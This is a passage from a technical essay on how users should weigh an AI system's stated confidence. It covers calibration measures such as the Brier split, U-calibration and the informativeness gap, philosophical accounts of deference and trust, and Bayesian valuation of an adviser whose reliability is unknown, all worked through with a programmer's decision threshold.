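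The converse also holds. If answers given 85% confidence are right only 40% of the time, a user who takes that number at face value and has a threshold between 0.4 and 0.85 will act on them when she should decline. The numbers are therefore calibrated exactly when no user who takes them at face value, whatever her stakes, could gain by relabelling them. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) credits this result to Foster and Vohra (1998).

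The restriction to policies that use only the number matters because a programmer who also uses other information can sometimes do better. Suppose that in the standard example, where a low number means a 40% chance of being right, a quarter of the low-number commands are simple queries. Of these, 85% are right, against 25% of the others, which averages to 40%. A system that reports 40% for all of them is calibrated, and a programmer who looks only at the number declines them all. If she also looks at the type of command, she can run the simple ones, each worth 0.25 on average, and raise her payoff from 0.30 to 0.325. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold on average over a population and do not cover individual decisions. Stronger forms of calibration, such as multicalibration, require the numbers to be calibrated within many groups of cases at once.

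Calibration alone also requires little knowledge. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts at random with probabilities that depend on past forecasts and outcomes.

### Informativeness minus calibration error

Real systems are never perfectly calibrated, so a face-value user needs to know what the errors cost her. The Brier score gives a simple answer. Suppose her task is to state a probability herself, and she simply repeats the system's number. If she doesn't ask, she states the overall frequency p, and her expected penalty is p(1 − p). If the system states s, and a share p(s) of such answers are right, repeating s has an expected penalty of

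(s − p(s))² + p(s)(1 − p(s)).

Averaging this over the system's replies and subtracting it from p(1 − p) gives

value of asking = Σ P(s)(p(s) − p)² − Σ P(s)(s − p(s))².

The sum before the minus sign is the informativeness term. It measures how much the accuracy after each reply differs from the overall accuracy, and the wording of the replies has no effect on it. The sum after the minus sign is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated number and the true frequency. Statisticians have split the Brier score this way since the 1960s, and Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that every proper scoring rule splits similarly.

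Suppose three advisers carry the same information as the system in the standard example but report different numbers. The first, 98/85, reports 98% where that system gives its high number and 85% where it gives its low one. The other two are 98/60 and 75/30. For all three, 90% of answers are right after the higher number and 40% after the lower one, so the informativeness term is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The calibration error for 98/85 is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.085, so its value is 0.06 − 0.085 = −0.025. A face-value user would state better probabilities by ignoring this adviser and always saying 70%.

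The programmer's payoff with λ = 4 is also a proper score, so it splits in the same way. Her informativeness term is 0.30, as before. Each reply adds 5 × |p(s) − 0.8|, weighted by how often the reply occurs, to her calibration error if the stated number and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of 0.8. Other replies add nothing.

| Adviser | Calibration error, Brier | Value of asking, Brier | What the programmer does | Calibration error, payoff | Value of asking, payoff |
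|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/40 (calibrated) | 0 | 0.060 | Acts on the high number | 0 | 0.30 |
| 98/85 | 0.085 | −0.025 | Always acts | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| 98/60 | 0.020 | 0.040 | Acts on the high number | 0 | 0.30 |
| 75/30 | 0.0175 | 0.0425 | Never acts | 0.30 | 0 |

### Where the errors fall

The adviser 98/60 overstates its low number by 20 percentage points, but this does the programmer no harm, because 60% and 40% are both below her threshold. The adviser 75/30 understates its high number by only 15 points, but this moves the number below her threshold and removes the whole value of asking. An error does harm only when it moves the number across the user's threshold. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who says 40% when the chance of rain is 20% and 60% when it is 80%. Despite these 20-point errors, someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes the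 same choices they would make with the true frequencies.

A tiny calibration error can make every decision wrong if the forecasts lie close to the threshold for acting. Hartline and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days that always turn out dry and 49.99% on days that always turn out wet. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Yet moving each forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point, to a constant 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated, so some of the measures that machine-learning researchers use give an error of nearly zero. Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to such forecasts, which mixes the wet and dry days together so that each number is about right. If the original forecasts are within ε of calibrated ones, this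 limits the decision loss to the order of √ε, and they prove that no method of processing the forecasts afterwards can guarantee a better order.

Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated number and true frequency, limits how much a user can lose by taking the number at face value. When s and p(s) lie on opposite sides of t, she loses (1 + λ)|p(s) − t| compared with a user who knows the true frequencies. This loss is at most (1 + λ)|p(s) − s|, so her average loss is at most 1 + λ times the average gap. An average gap of 0.03, which Damani and colleagues reached on HotpotQA, would cap the programmer's loss at about 0.15. For a user with λ = 99, the cap is 3, which is three times what she gains from a right answer and too high to reassure her.

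The table also shows that the Brier score can rank advisers against a user's interest. It puts 75/30 slightly ahead of 98/60, but 98/60 is worth 0.30 to the programmer and 75/30 is worth nothing. The score averages over users with all thresholds, and the two advisers harm different users. The 98/60 adviser harms those with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.98, who act on the high number when they shouldn't. Asking it is worth −0.60 to a user with λ = 19. The 75/30 adviser harms those with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4, who would have acted on everything and now decline answers that were worth acting on. It also withholds the full benefit from everyone with a threshold between 0.75 and 0.9, including the programmer.

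Even 98/60 misleads her about how much she will gain. When it reports 98%, she expects to gain 5 × 0.98 − 4 = 0.90 from acting, but her average gain is 0.50. She therefore values asking at 0.54 per case, when it is worth 0.30. If asking costs 0.40 in fees and delay, she will still ask, and lose 0.10 per case on average. A calibrated adviser would have shown her the correct expected gain as well as whether to act.

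In *Measuring Informativeness Gap of (Mis)Calibrated Predictors*, Feng and Tang (2025) try to show why it matters where a forecaster's errors fall, using forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster nearly always says 0% or 100% and is right, but on a few days it says 49% when the chance of rain is 51%, or the reverse. Another says 99% on every wet day and 1% on every dry day. Feng and Tang claim that the average gap between the forecast and the chance of rain is of the same magnitude for both. But they also claim that someone who takes the first forecaster at face value never does worse than with a constant forecast of 50%, while someone who takes the second at face value sometimes does.

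The claim about the middle of the scale is correct. Only users with thresholds between 49% and 51% ever act wrongly, and their small losses on a few days are outweighed by their gains on all the others. The claim about the ends of the scale seems to be a mistake. Anyone with a threshold between 1% and 99% acts on every wet day and no dry day, which is perfect. Anyone with a threshold above 99% never acts, but she wouldn't have acted on a forecast of 50% either. She misses the benefit of acting on days when rain was certain, so she is worse off than with a recalibrated version of the same forecaster, but not worse off than with the constant forecast. (The average gaps differ as well. They are 0.01 for the forecaster that says 1% and 99%, and at most 0.002 for the other.)

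Small errors at the ends of the scale can be very harmful. Suppose the forecaster says 99% when the chance of rain is 98%, and 1% when it is 2%. A user with a threshold of 98.5% now acts on the 99% days and loses, on average, a third of her potential gain each time. If the forecast were always 50%, she would not have acted. If a forecaster instead says 51% when the chance is 50%, the error is still one point, but a user with a threshold of 50.5% loses on average only a hundredth of her potential gain each time she acts on it. As a share of potential gain, the loss is about 33 times as large near the top of the scale, because users with thresholds there risk much more relative to what they could gain.

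### Measures for users with unknown payoffs

A provider who doesn't know the users' thresholds can't tell which row of a table like the one above applies. The Brier score averages over users with different thresholds, but several recent measures of calibration use the result for the worst-off user instead.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, ask whether any face-value user would do better to ignore the forecasts and go by the overall frequency. U-calibration error is the most that any such user could lose by following the forecasts instead, across all decisions with bounded payoffs. They show that optimising forecasts for a single score such as Brier can't keep this error low. For example, the advisers 98/60 and 75/30 both have positive value on the Brier score, but each harms some users. Calibration does keep the error low, but it isn't necessary. Hu and Wu describe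 a forecaster who says 25% when the event never happens and 75% when it always does. These forecasts are poorly calibrated, but their U-calibration error is zero because no user would do better with a constant 50%.

Hu and Wu's measure, calibration decision loss, is the most that any user who takes an adviser's stated numbers at face value could gain by replacing each one with the frequency at which such statements prove right. It is zero only for perfect calibration. It always lies between the square of the average gap and twice the average gap, so the average gap can greatly overstate the harm.

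Neither measure is enough for someone choosing between two miscalibrated advisers. Feng and Tang define the informativeness gap as the largest amount by which any face-value user would do better with one adviser than with the other. The gap depends on which adviser is measured against which, and it can be large both ways if the advisers suit different people. U-calibration error is the special case in which the rival adviser always reports the overall frequency, and calibration decision loss is the case in which the rival is the recalibrated version of the same adviser. If both advisers are calibrated, a gap of zero in one direction means that Blackwell's ordering ranks them.

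For a yes-or-no question, acting on a right answer has a payoff of 1 − t and acting on a wrong one has a payoff of −t, where t is the threshold for acting. The gap is twice the largest difference between the two advisers' payoffs, in the chosen direction, at any threshold. The doubling allows for decisions in which declining to act is a bet on the opposite answer. On this scale, the three advisers compare as follows.

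| Adviser | Average gap | U-calibration error | Calibration decision loss | Value of asking at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98/85 | 0.228 | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.50 |
| 98/60 | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 75/30 | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.18 | 0 |

98/85 is the worst by every measure, but the ranking of the other two depends on the measure. 75/30 is better by U-calibration error, and 98/60 is better by calibration decision loss. The informativeness gap is 0.18 in favour of 98/60, at a threshold of about 0.75, and 0.16 in favour of 75/30, at about 0.6. A provider that doesn't know who its users are has little reason to prefer either. The choice is easy for the programmer because she knows her threshold is 0.8. Worst-case measures are useful to people who publish forecasts for strangers, but someone who knows her stakes can do better by comparing advisers at her own threshold.

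A low error for every user is also easier to achieve than strict calibration. Suppose a forecaster must handle any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. With Foster and Vohra's method, average calibration error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3) over T forecasts, and no method can make it shrink faster than T^(−0.472). With Kleinberg and colleagues' method, average U-calibration error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), and Hu and Wu achieve nearly the same rate for calibration decision loss. After a million forecasts, ignoring constants, these three rates give 0.01, 0.0015 and 0.001.

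Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration, which defines what forecasts must satisfy to serve a given set of users. Each user has a loss function and a decision rule that would be best if the forecasts were true. Forecasts are decision-calibrated for the set if the loss a user calculates from them equals, on average, the loss she incurs, for every loss function and every rule in the set. No user would then do better by borrowing another's rule, and each can predict her average loss without waiting for outcomes. Acting on such forecasts at face value is also the minimax policy for users who guard against the worst case.

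Naming the users helps most when there are many possible outcomes. A forecast over a hundred skin diseases is a list of a hundred probabilities, and full calibration requires the disease frequencies to match the list for every list the model might produce. The data needed to check this grows exponentially with the number of diseases. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially. Zhao and colleagues tested a recalibration method based on this idea on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It led to better decisions than existing methods. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when users have only two actions.

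Zhao and colleagues prove that for people who either accept the model's top answer or say "I don't know", decision calibration is equivalent to calibration of the confidence in the top answer, whatever the loss from abstaining. The programmer, like anyone deciding whether to act on an AI system's answer, therefore needs only a single calibrated percentage to get both guarantees.

### Language models as forecasters of rain and Bitcoin

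Feng and Tang tested their measure on four language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. Each model gave probabilities for ten kinds of event. Two were rain on a single day and rain on two consecutive days, and for these the models saw only temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover and pressure. The other eight were Bitcoin closing up by at least a certain amount, from $100 to $3,000 or from 0.5% to 4%. For these the models saw thirty days of prices and a summary of the news.

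Four models make six pairs, so ten events gave sixty comparisons. In more than 80% of them, one model was at most 0.05 worse than the other for every face-value user, and with a tolerance of 0.1 this held for practically all of them. In nearly 60% of the comparisons, one model was better by more than 0.1 for at least some of these users, while the other never was. Conflicts between users, like the one between 98/60 and 75/30, seem to have been fairly mild for these models.

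Feng and Tang then look closely at two cases in which the usual scores give little guidance.

| Event and models | Brier penalty | Average gap | Largest advantage over the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on a single day: Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215, at a threshold of 0.65 |
| Rain on a single day: Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082, at a threshold of 0.23 |
| Bitcoin up $100: Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118, at a threshold of 0.67 |
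| Bitcoin up $100: GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042, at a threshold of 0.37 |

On rain, Gemini had the better Brier penalty and Qwen had a very slightly smaller average gap. The informativeness gap clearly favours Gemini. In the terms of the standard example, a user who gains 1 if it rains and loses 1.86 if it doesn't (a threshold of 0.65) would earn about 0.31 more per day with Gemini's forecasts. Qwen's largest advantage, for a user with a threshold of 0.23, is about 0.05 per day. On Bitcoin, the two models were almost tied on both usual scores, and the informativeness gap again favours Gemini.

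These comparisons show which model is better to follow, but not whether either is worth following. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Both models did worse than this on the Bitcoin event, and so did Qwen on rain. Measured by Brier score, asking either model about Bitcoin therefore had negative value for a user who took its forecast at face value, and the informativeness gap only identified the less harmful model. U-calibration error would have been more relevant.

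They also applied six standard recalibration methods to all forty combinations of model and event, fitting each method on 45% of the data and testing it on the rest. These methods aim to reduce the average gap, but they often made the forecasts less useful to at least one user. Temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor, left at least one user who took the forecasts at face value more than 0.05 worse off in nearly half of the cases. Histogram binning, which replaces nearby numbers with their average, did so in about 30%. A method that fits a smooth curve and then bins the results caused the least harm. Adding a penalty for the informativeness gap to the fitting procedure reduced the harm from temperature scaling and, to a lesser extent, from some other methods.

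Temperature scaling can make some numbers less accurate. The adviser 75/30 should say 90% and 40%, so both of its numbers are too low. Doubling the log-odds raises 75% to 90%, but it lowers 30% to 16%, further from the correct 40%. The programmer gets her full 0.30, but people with thresholds between 0.16 and 0.3 now decline answers that they were right to act on.

### Whether a user who can recalibrate needs calibration

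A Bayesian, who treats each number as a label, will object that she doesn't need the numbers to be calibrated, because she gets the full 0.30 from 98/85, 98/60 and 75/30 alike. Foster and Hart state that the score left after removing the calibration error is the best score anyone could reach by relabelling the forecasts. On this view, calibration error is a defect of wording that a competent reader corrects, and a provider should instead work on making the numbers more informative, which no reader can do.

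The objection is right about how useful the numbers are to someone who knows what accuracy each one corresponds to. But learning this takes data, and the amount depends on the stakes. To confirm by a margin of two standard errors that a label with a true accuracy of 90% is above her threshold of 80%, the programmer needs about 36 outcomes with that label. A user with λ = 99, whose label has a true accuracy of 99.5% against a threshold of 99%, needs roughly 800. The requirement applies to each label separately, and a system that uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 has many labels. Users who never learn the outcomes, like the hospitals, can't collect this data. A provider can pool the outcomes of thousands of users and do the relabelling once for all of them.

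Foster and Hart give providers another reason to concentrate on calibration. If forecasts are well calibrated by the Brier measure, they are well calibrated by every bounded proper score, and so for every user with bounded payoffs. This isn't true of informativeness, as they show by constructing two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which is at least as informative as the other by the Brier score but less informative by another proper score. A provider can therefore certify calibration for all these users with a single measurement, but can't certify in the same way that its forecasts are more informative than a competitor's.

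This division of labour works only if the provider's questions resemble the user's. In the standard example, the system gives the high number with 77% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If it is right 70% of the time overall, it is calibrated when it states the high number as 90%. Suppose a user asks harder questions, on which the system is right only 40% of the time, and the two percentages stay the same. The high number then raises the odds of a right answer from 2:3 to about 2.6:1, a probability of 72%. The system still states 90%. The programmer trusts that figure because the provider has honestly certified it, so he acts and loses an average of 0.40 each time. A Bayesian who knew only that her questions were harder than usual, and roughly by how much, would have declined to act.

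## The view that one should defer only where trust holds at the decision threshold

A face-value user decides by someone else's probability instead of her own. Philosophers who study deference ask when she would rather have a decision made with an expert's credences than with hers. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare this to giving someone power of attorney, since the payoffs are still the user's and only the probabilities come from the expert. She must choose whether to decide by the expert's number before she hears it, whereas in Good's theorem she hears the number first and then decides by her own updated opinion.

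### Experts who doubt themselves

The most familiar answer is a principle called Reflection, which tells the user to adopt the expert's opinions as soon as she learns them. Let u stand for the user's probabilities, e for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of opinions that the expert might have. Then for any claim q,

u(q | e = ρ) = ρ(q).

A user who treats an AI system this way expects it to be calibrated.

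Reflection fails when the expert is modest, meaning that it isn't certain it is the expert. Suppose a programmer has two AI systems, A and B, and wants to defer to whichever is better at database commands, but doesn't know which one is. A is 70% confident that it is the better one, and B is 60% confident that it is. If she learns that A is better, she must be certain of it. But Reflection requires her to adopt A's confidence, which is only 70%. The same conflict arises with any modest expert, so Reflection would rule out deferring to anyone who might have such doubts.

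*The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013) traces the clock example from Good's theorem to a conflict of this kind. Someone who glances at the clock can't be sure what her evidence is, so she can't be sure what it is rational to believe. The usual repair, New Reflection, tells the user to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert:

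u(q | e = ρ) = ρ(q | e = ρ).

If A learned that it was the better system, it would raise its 70% to 100%, and the conflict would disappear.

This repair lets a user "defer" to an adviser she knows to be misleading. Suppose AI system A is 80% confident that system B is better, and B is 80% confident that A is better. Each would become certain that it was the better system if it learned that it was, so a user who thinks A and B are equally likely to be better satisfies New Reflection. Suppose she then lets the better system choose her side of an even-odds bet on which of them is better. If A is better, it bets on B, and if B is better, it bets on A, so she knows beforehand that she will lose. New Reflection allows this because it constrains only what an adviser would think with more information, while her bet depends on what the adviser thinks now.

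With the original pair, the same bet wins every time because A bets on A and B bets on B, so modesty alone is no reason to keep a decision for oneself.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means expecting to do at least as well, in every decision, by choosing whatever is best by the expert's probabilities as by choosing for oneself. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on the user's opinions, which they call Total Trust. Given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at or above any level, the user's estimate is too, and likewise below. If E(X) is the expert's estimate of a quantity X and U is the user's, then for every X and every level t,

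U(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t and U(X | E(X) ≤ t) ≤ t.

If X is 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the estimates are probabilities that the answer is right.

For the choice between acting and declining, the proof takes two lines. A user who acts whenever the stated confidence s is at least t has an expected payoff of

u(s ≥ t) · (1 + λ) · [u(right | s ≥ t) − t].

Acting only when the stated confidence is at or above her threshold t is at least as good as always declining exactly when the answers she acts on are right with probability t or more. It is at least as good as always acting exactly when the answers she skips are right with probability t or less. The policy is therefore acceptable to her if and only if both halves of the trust condition hold at her own threshold.

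The general proof starts in the same way. Suppose trust fails, so that when the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the user expects only a smaller amount, a. Now suppose she must choose between X and a fixed sum that is just below t, but above a and above any possible expert estimate lower than t. The expert's probabilities favour X exactly when its estimate is at least t, but the user then expects less from X than from the fixed sum, so she would do better to take the sum every time than to defer to the expert.

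For the other direction, suppose the user trusts the expert but would rather take some particular option than follow the expert's advice. Because she trusts its estimates, the expert must also expect that option to beat its own advice in at least one of the states it might be in. (This can happen only if the expert is unsure what it will advise.) Consider the state and option for which this expected advantage is largest. Leaving ties aside, the expert must be recommending that option in that state, since any option it rated higher would have a larger advantage still. The option and the advice are then the same, so the true difference between them is zero. The user can work this out, so her own estimate of the difference is zero given that the expert's estimate is at its maximum, which is above zero. This contradicts the assumption that she trusts it.

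The condition has to cover every quantity because trusting an expert's probabilities isn't always enough. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, the user assigns 17%, 56% and 27% to three possibilities, and she trusts the expert's probability for each possibility and for every combination of them. But a bet that pays 29, −3 and −13 in the three cases looks favourable to the expert whatever its opinions turn out to be, while she expects to lose 0.26 on it. The programmer can ignore this because her payoff depends only on whether the answer is right.

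Dorst and colleagues also describe which experts a user can trust in this way. The user's own opinion must be a weighted average of the opinions the expert might have. Each of those opinions must in turn be a weighted average of the other candidates' opinions and the opinion that candidate would have if it learned that it was the expert. In the first pair of AI systems, A gives itself 70%, which lies between 100% and the 40% that B gives A, and B also passes. A programmer who gives A between 40% and 70% can therefore trust the better system about which one is better. In the misleading pair, A gives itself 20%, which doesn't lie between 100% and the 80% that B gives A, so nobody who thinks A might be the expert can trust the expert.

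### Trust and expected accuracy

A user trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own on every strictly proper score. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a short, direct proof for all quantities at once. The proof measures the inaccuracy of someone's estimates by penalising each losing bet she would accept and each winning bet she would refuse if she relied on them, in proportion to the amount at stake. The user's penalty and the expert's can differ only on bets where they disagree. If she trusts the expert, she expects its verdict on each of those bets to be at least as good as hers.

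A better score on one scoring rule doesn't establish trust. The advisers 98/60 and 75/30 both have a better expected Brier score than a user who always says 70%, yet each harms users at some thresholds. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. On that view, a programmer who only faces a threshold of 0.8 should score her adviser only at 0.8.

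### Trust about one question

Hardly anyone deserves deference on everything, so *Deference Done Better* also defines local versions of its conditions. Local trust applies the same condition as trust, but only to quantities that depend on a given question. A later post, *Local Trust*, develops these local versions with the example of a weather service. People should use its probabilities when deciding whether to take an umbrella, but they should probably ignore any forecast it makes of Nvidia's share price in ten years.

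Local trust is weaker than Reflection even when the expert has no doubts about itself. The post describes a forecaster called Alice and a user who expects her forecasts to turn out as follows:

| Alice's forecast | Share of days | Chance of rain, in the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

The user doesn't reflect Alice, because a forecast of 75% leads the user to believe 70%. But the user trusts Alice about rain. When Alice says 75% or more, the chance of rain is exactly 75%, because the days when she is certain make up for her overconfidence on the others. Suppose the user gains 1 by acting if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't, so that a forecast of 75% is just enough to act on. If she follows Alice, she gains 1 on the days when Alice is certain (a fifteenth of all days) and loses an average of 0.2 on the days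 when Alice says 75% (a third of all days). Overall, she does exactly as well as if she never acted. With any other stakes, she does at least as well by following Alice as by deciding without her.

She would do even better to hear the forecast and then form her own opinion. At the same stakes, she would act only when Alice says 100%, and would earn about 0.07 a day. The post makes the general point that Alice's number is a better basis for decisions than the user's prior opinion, and that the user's opinion after hearing the number is better than either.

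If the user trusted Alice about everything, and Alice was certain of her own forecasts, the user would also satisfy Reflection. Trusting her about everything would include trusting her about a one-dollar bet on rain that is called off unless she says 75%. When she does say 75%, she would pay up to 75 cents for this bet and the user only 70, so the user doesn't trust her about it. Local trust doesn't cover this bet, because it covers only bets that depend on rain alone.

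### The test at a threshold of 0.8

The programmer can now test the four advisers from the standard example, who all carry the same information under different numbers.

| Adviser | Right when the number is 0.8 or more | Right when it is below 0.8 | Trust at 0.8 | Thresholds at which trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/40 | 90% | 40% | Holds | None |
| 98/60 | 90% | 40% | Holds | 0.9 to 0.98 |
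| 98/85 | 70% | No cases | Fails | 0.7 to 0.85, 0.9 to 0.98 |
| 75/30 | No cases | 70% | Holds | 0.3 to 0.4 |

98/60 is badly calibrated but passes, and she earns the full 0.30 by letting it decide. 98/85 fails because it always reports a number above 0.8. She therefore learns nothing from hearing that the number is above 0.8, and still thinks the answer has a 70% chance of being right, which is too low to act on.

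A bookmaker could exploit a programmer who took 98/85 at face value anyway. Before she asks, the bookmaker offers her a bet that pays her 4 if the answer is wrong and costs her 1 if it is right. The bet is worth 0.5 to her, so she would pay a fee of 0.1 for it. She then asks, hears 98% or 85%, and acts, gaining 1 if the answer is right and losing 4 if it is wrong. The bet and the action cancel out, so she loses the 0.1 fee either way. Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss of this kind exactly when trust fails for some decision.

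The last column shows how narrowly a judgement of trust can apply. A colleague with λ = 7, and so a threshold of 0.875, acts when the adviser reports 98% confidence and declines when it reports 85%. She can trust this adviser and gains 0.12 per case by asking it, although the programmer loses 0.50 per case by doing so. The programmer, however, would have to stop trusting the 98/60 adviser if her next command could do enough damage to raise λ to 19.

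Trust at the threshold rules out an expected loss from following the number but doesn't guarantee a gain, so the programmer still has to calculate what asking is worth. For example, 75/30 passes at 0.8 only because it never leads her to act.

### How a user comes to trust an AI system

Trust at one threshold is much easier to check than calibration. If the programmer couldn't ask for the system's confidence, she would decline, because its answers are right 70% of the time and her threshold is 80%. If the answers with confidence above 0.8 are right at least 80% of the time, the rest must be right less than 80% of the time, or the average couldn't be 70%. She therefore has to check only the numbers above 0.8, and she can pool them. The 36 or so outcomes she needed for a single label are enough for all of these numbers together, even if the system uses twenty different ones.

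But the main weakness of the trust condition as practical advice is that the theorem doesn't refer to outcomes. Every probability in the condition is the user's own, and someone replying in the discussion under *Local Trust* accepts that only her subjective reaction to Alice's forecasts matters, whether or not Alice is calibrated.

The programmer who relied on a provider's certificate for harder questions fully met the condition but still lost on average when he acted.

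Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should treat a reliable system's output as one strong reason among others, not as a replacement for their own reasons. He thinks users should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or revisit that deference when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

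The first condition would have protected the programmer with the harder questions. The second is stricter than his decision requires, since 98/60's low number is always 20 points too high and this doesn't harm him. Lange doesn't say how long a system's record must be, and the answer depends on the stakes.

The fourth condition applies to the simple queries from the previous section, which are usually right despite their low stated confidence. Trust at the 0.8 threshold holds for low-confidence commands as a whole but fails for these queries, so a programmer who can recognise them should defer to the stated confidence only for other commands.

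## The view that unknown reliability is one more thing to average over

A user needs some opinion of how good an AI system is to decide whether to trust it at her threshold, and she may know little about a new system. When it reports high confidence, it might have a 90% chance of being right, or the report might be uninformative. Bayesian decision analysts hold that she can treat this doubt like any other. She assigns a probability to each kind of adviser the system might be, works out what its reply would mean from each kind, and averages the results.

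The method comes from work on human experts. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, described how a decision-maker can write down what she knows about an expert, use Bayes' theorem to combine the expert's opinion with her own, and calculate what the expert is worth to her. Morris counted anyone who gives a judgement on uncertain matters as an expert, as DeGroot (1987) notes in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, so an expert in this sense may have poor judgement.

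Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, worked out what such a user should believe after hearing a number. They used log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 for a probability of 50%. In their example, the user thinks an event is as likely as not. She expects the adviser's stated log-odds to be about 1 if the event is going to happen and about −1 if it isn't, with a variance of 1.25 in both cases. Most of this variance comes from the adviser's imperfect judgement, and the rest from the difficulty of putting a belief into numbers. If the adviser states log-odds of q, Bayes' theorem gives her log-odds of

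2q/1.25 = 1.6q.

She therefore believes 75% when the adviser states 67%, and 92% when it states 82%. An adviser can also be too cautious, so doubting it needn't mean moving its numbers towards 50%. She would accept the numbers as stated if the variance were 2, and would move them towards 50% only if it were larger.

The frequencies in this approach are the user's own expectations. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, mention three ways to understand how often it rains when a forecaster says 80%: as a long-run frequency, the frequency in a finite record, or the probability that an observer assigns. They adopt the last. An observer can assign this probability before seeing any forecasts, so she can calculate the value of asking an adviser that has no record.

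### An adviser that may be informative or random

Suppose the programmer gives probability r to the system being informative, as in the standard example. If it isn't, it still gives the high number in 60% of cases, but it does so at random, and 70% of its answers are right whichever number it gives. Hearing the high number doesn't change r, because both kinds give it equally often. After a high number, she therefore believes the answer is right with probability

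0.9r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.7 + 0.2r,

and acting is worth 5(0.7 + 0.2r) − 4 = r − 0.5. After a low number, her probability is 0.7 − 0.3r, which is always below her threshold of 0.8, so she declines. Since 60% of replies are high,

value of asking = 0.6 × max(0, r − 0.5).

She should ignore the system unless she thinks it is more likely than not to be informative. If she could first learn whether it was informative, she would use it only if it was, and her expected payoff would be 0.30r.

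| r | Right after a high number | Value of asking, kind unknown | Value of asking, kind revealed first | Value of learning the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 | 85% | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 88% | 0.240 | 0.270 | 0.030 |
| 1.00 | 90% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

At r = 0.75, she acts on every high number because she expects 85% of those answers to be right, although the true figure is either 90% or 70%. If it is 70%, she loses 0.5 on average each time she acts. She acts when the figure is 70% in 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of cases, which lowers her average payoff by 0.075, the whole difference between 0.225 and 0.15.

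Not knowing the kind can't make the calculated value negative, because she can always ignore the reply. For a single query, a system with a one-in-four chance of being random is the same to her as a standard system whose reply is replaced with a random one a quarter of the time. That replacement is a garbling, so the reply can't be worth more to her than the standard system's. Her doubts also narrow the range of stakes at which asking is useful. At r = 0.75, the reply moves her probability to 85% or 47.5%, so it can change her decision only if her threshold lies between those figures. If she knew the system was standard, the range would be 40% to 90%.

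The last column of the table shows the most time she should spend to learn the kind before a single query. It is largest at r = 0.5, where she is closest to changing her mind about using the system. If she expects to ask 100 times at r = 0.75, an audit that revealed the kind would be worth up to 7.5 hours of her time, minus the value of whatever she would have learned anyway from using the system.

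### What a test question is worth

She can also learn about the system by testing it. Whether the system is random or someone garbles its replies afresh each time doesn't matter for one query, but it matters over many, because a random system stays random and she can see that in its record. She can't tell which kind she has from the high and low numbers alone, since both kinds give them in the same proportions, so she has to learn which answers were right.

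| Reply and result | If informative | If random | Effect on the odds that it is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, right | 54% | 42% | × 1.29 |
| High, wrong | 6% | 18% | × 0.33 |
| Low, right | 16% | 28% | × 0.57 |
| Low, wrong | 24% | 12% | × 2 |

At r = 0.5, asking has no value for her next decision. Suppose she first gives the system one question and scores the answer. With probability 0.48, the system gives a high number and is right, which raises r to 0.5625 and makes the next query worth 0.0375. With probability 0.18, it gives a low number and is wrong, which raises r to 0.667 and makes the next query worth 0.10. The other two results lower r, and she then ignores the system. On average, the next query is worth

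0.48 × 0.0375 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.036.

Scoring two questions raises this to 0.049, and scoring twenty raises it to about 0.12. The limit is 0.15, because there is only an even chance that the system is worth 0.30, however many questions she scores.

A query can therefore be worth making to learn about the AI. If the programmer writes a command herself anyway, she can also ask the system for its answer and its confidence, then score its answer against her own. The query doesn't help with that job, but if she has 100 more jobs of the same kind, it raises her expected total by about 3.6 hours.

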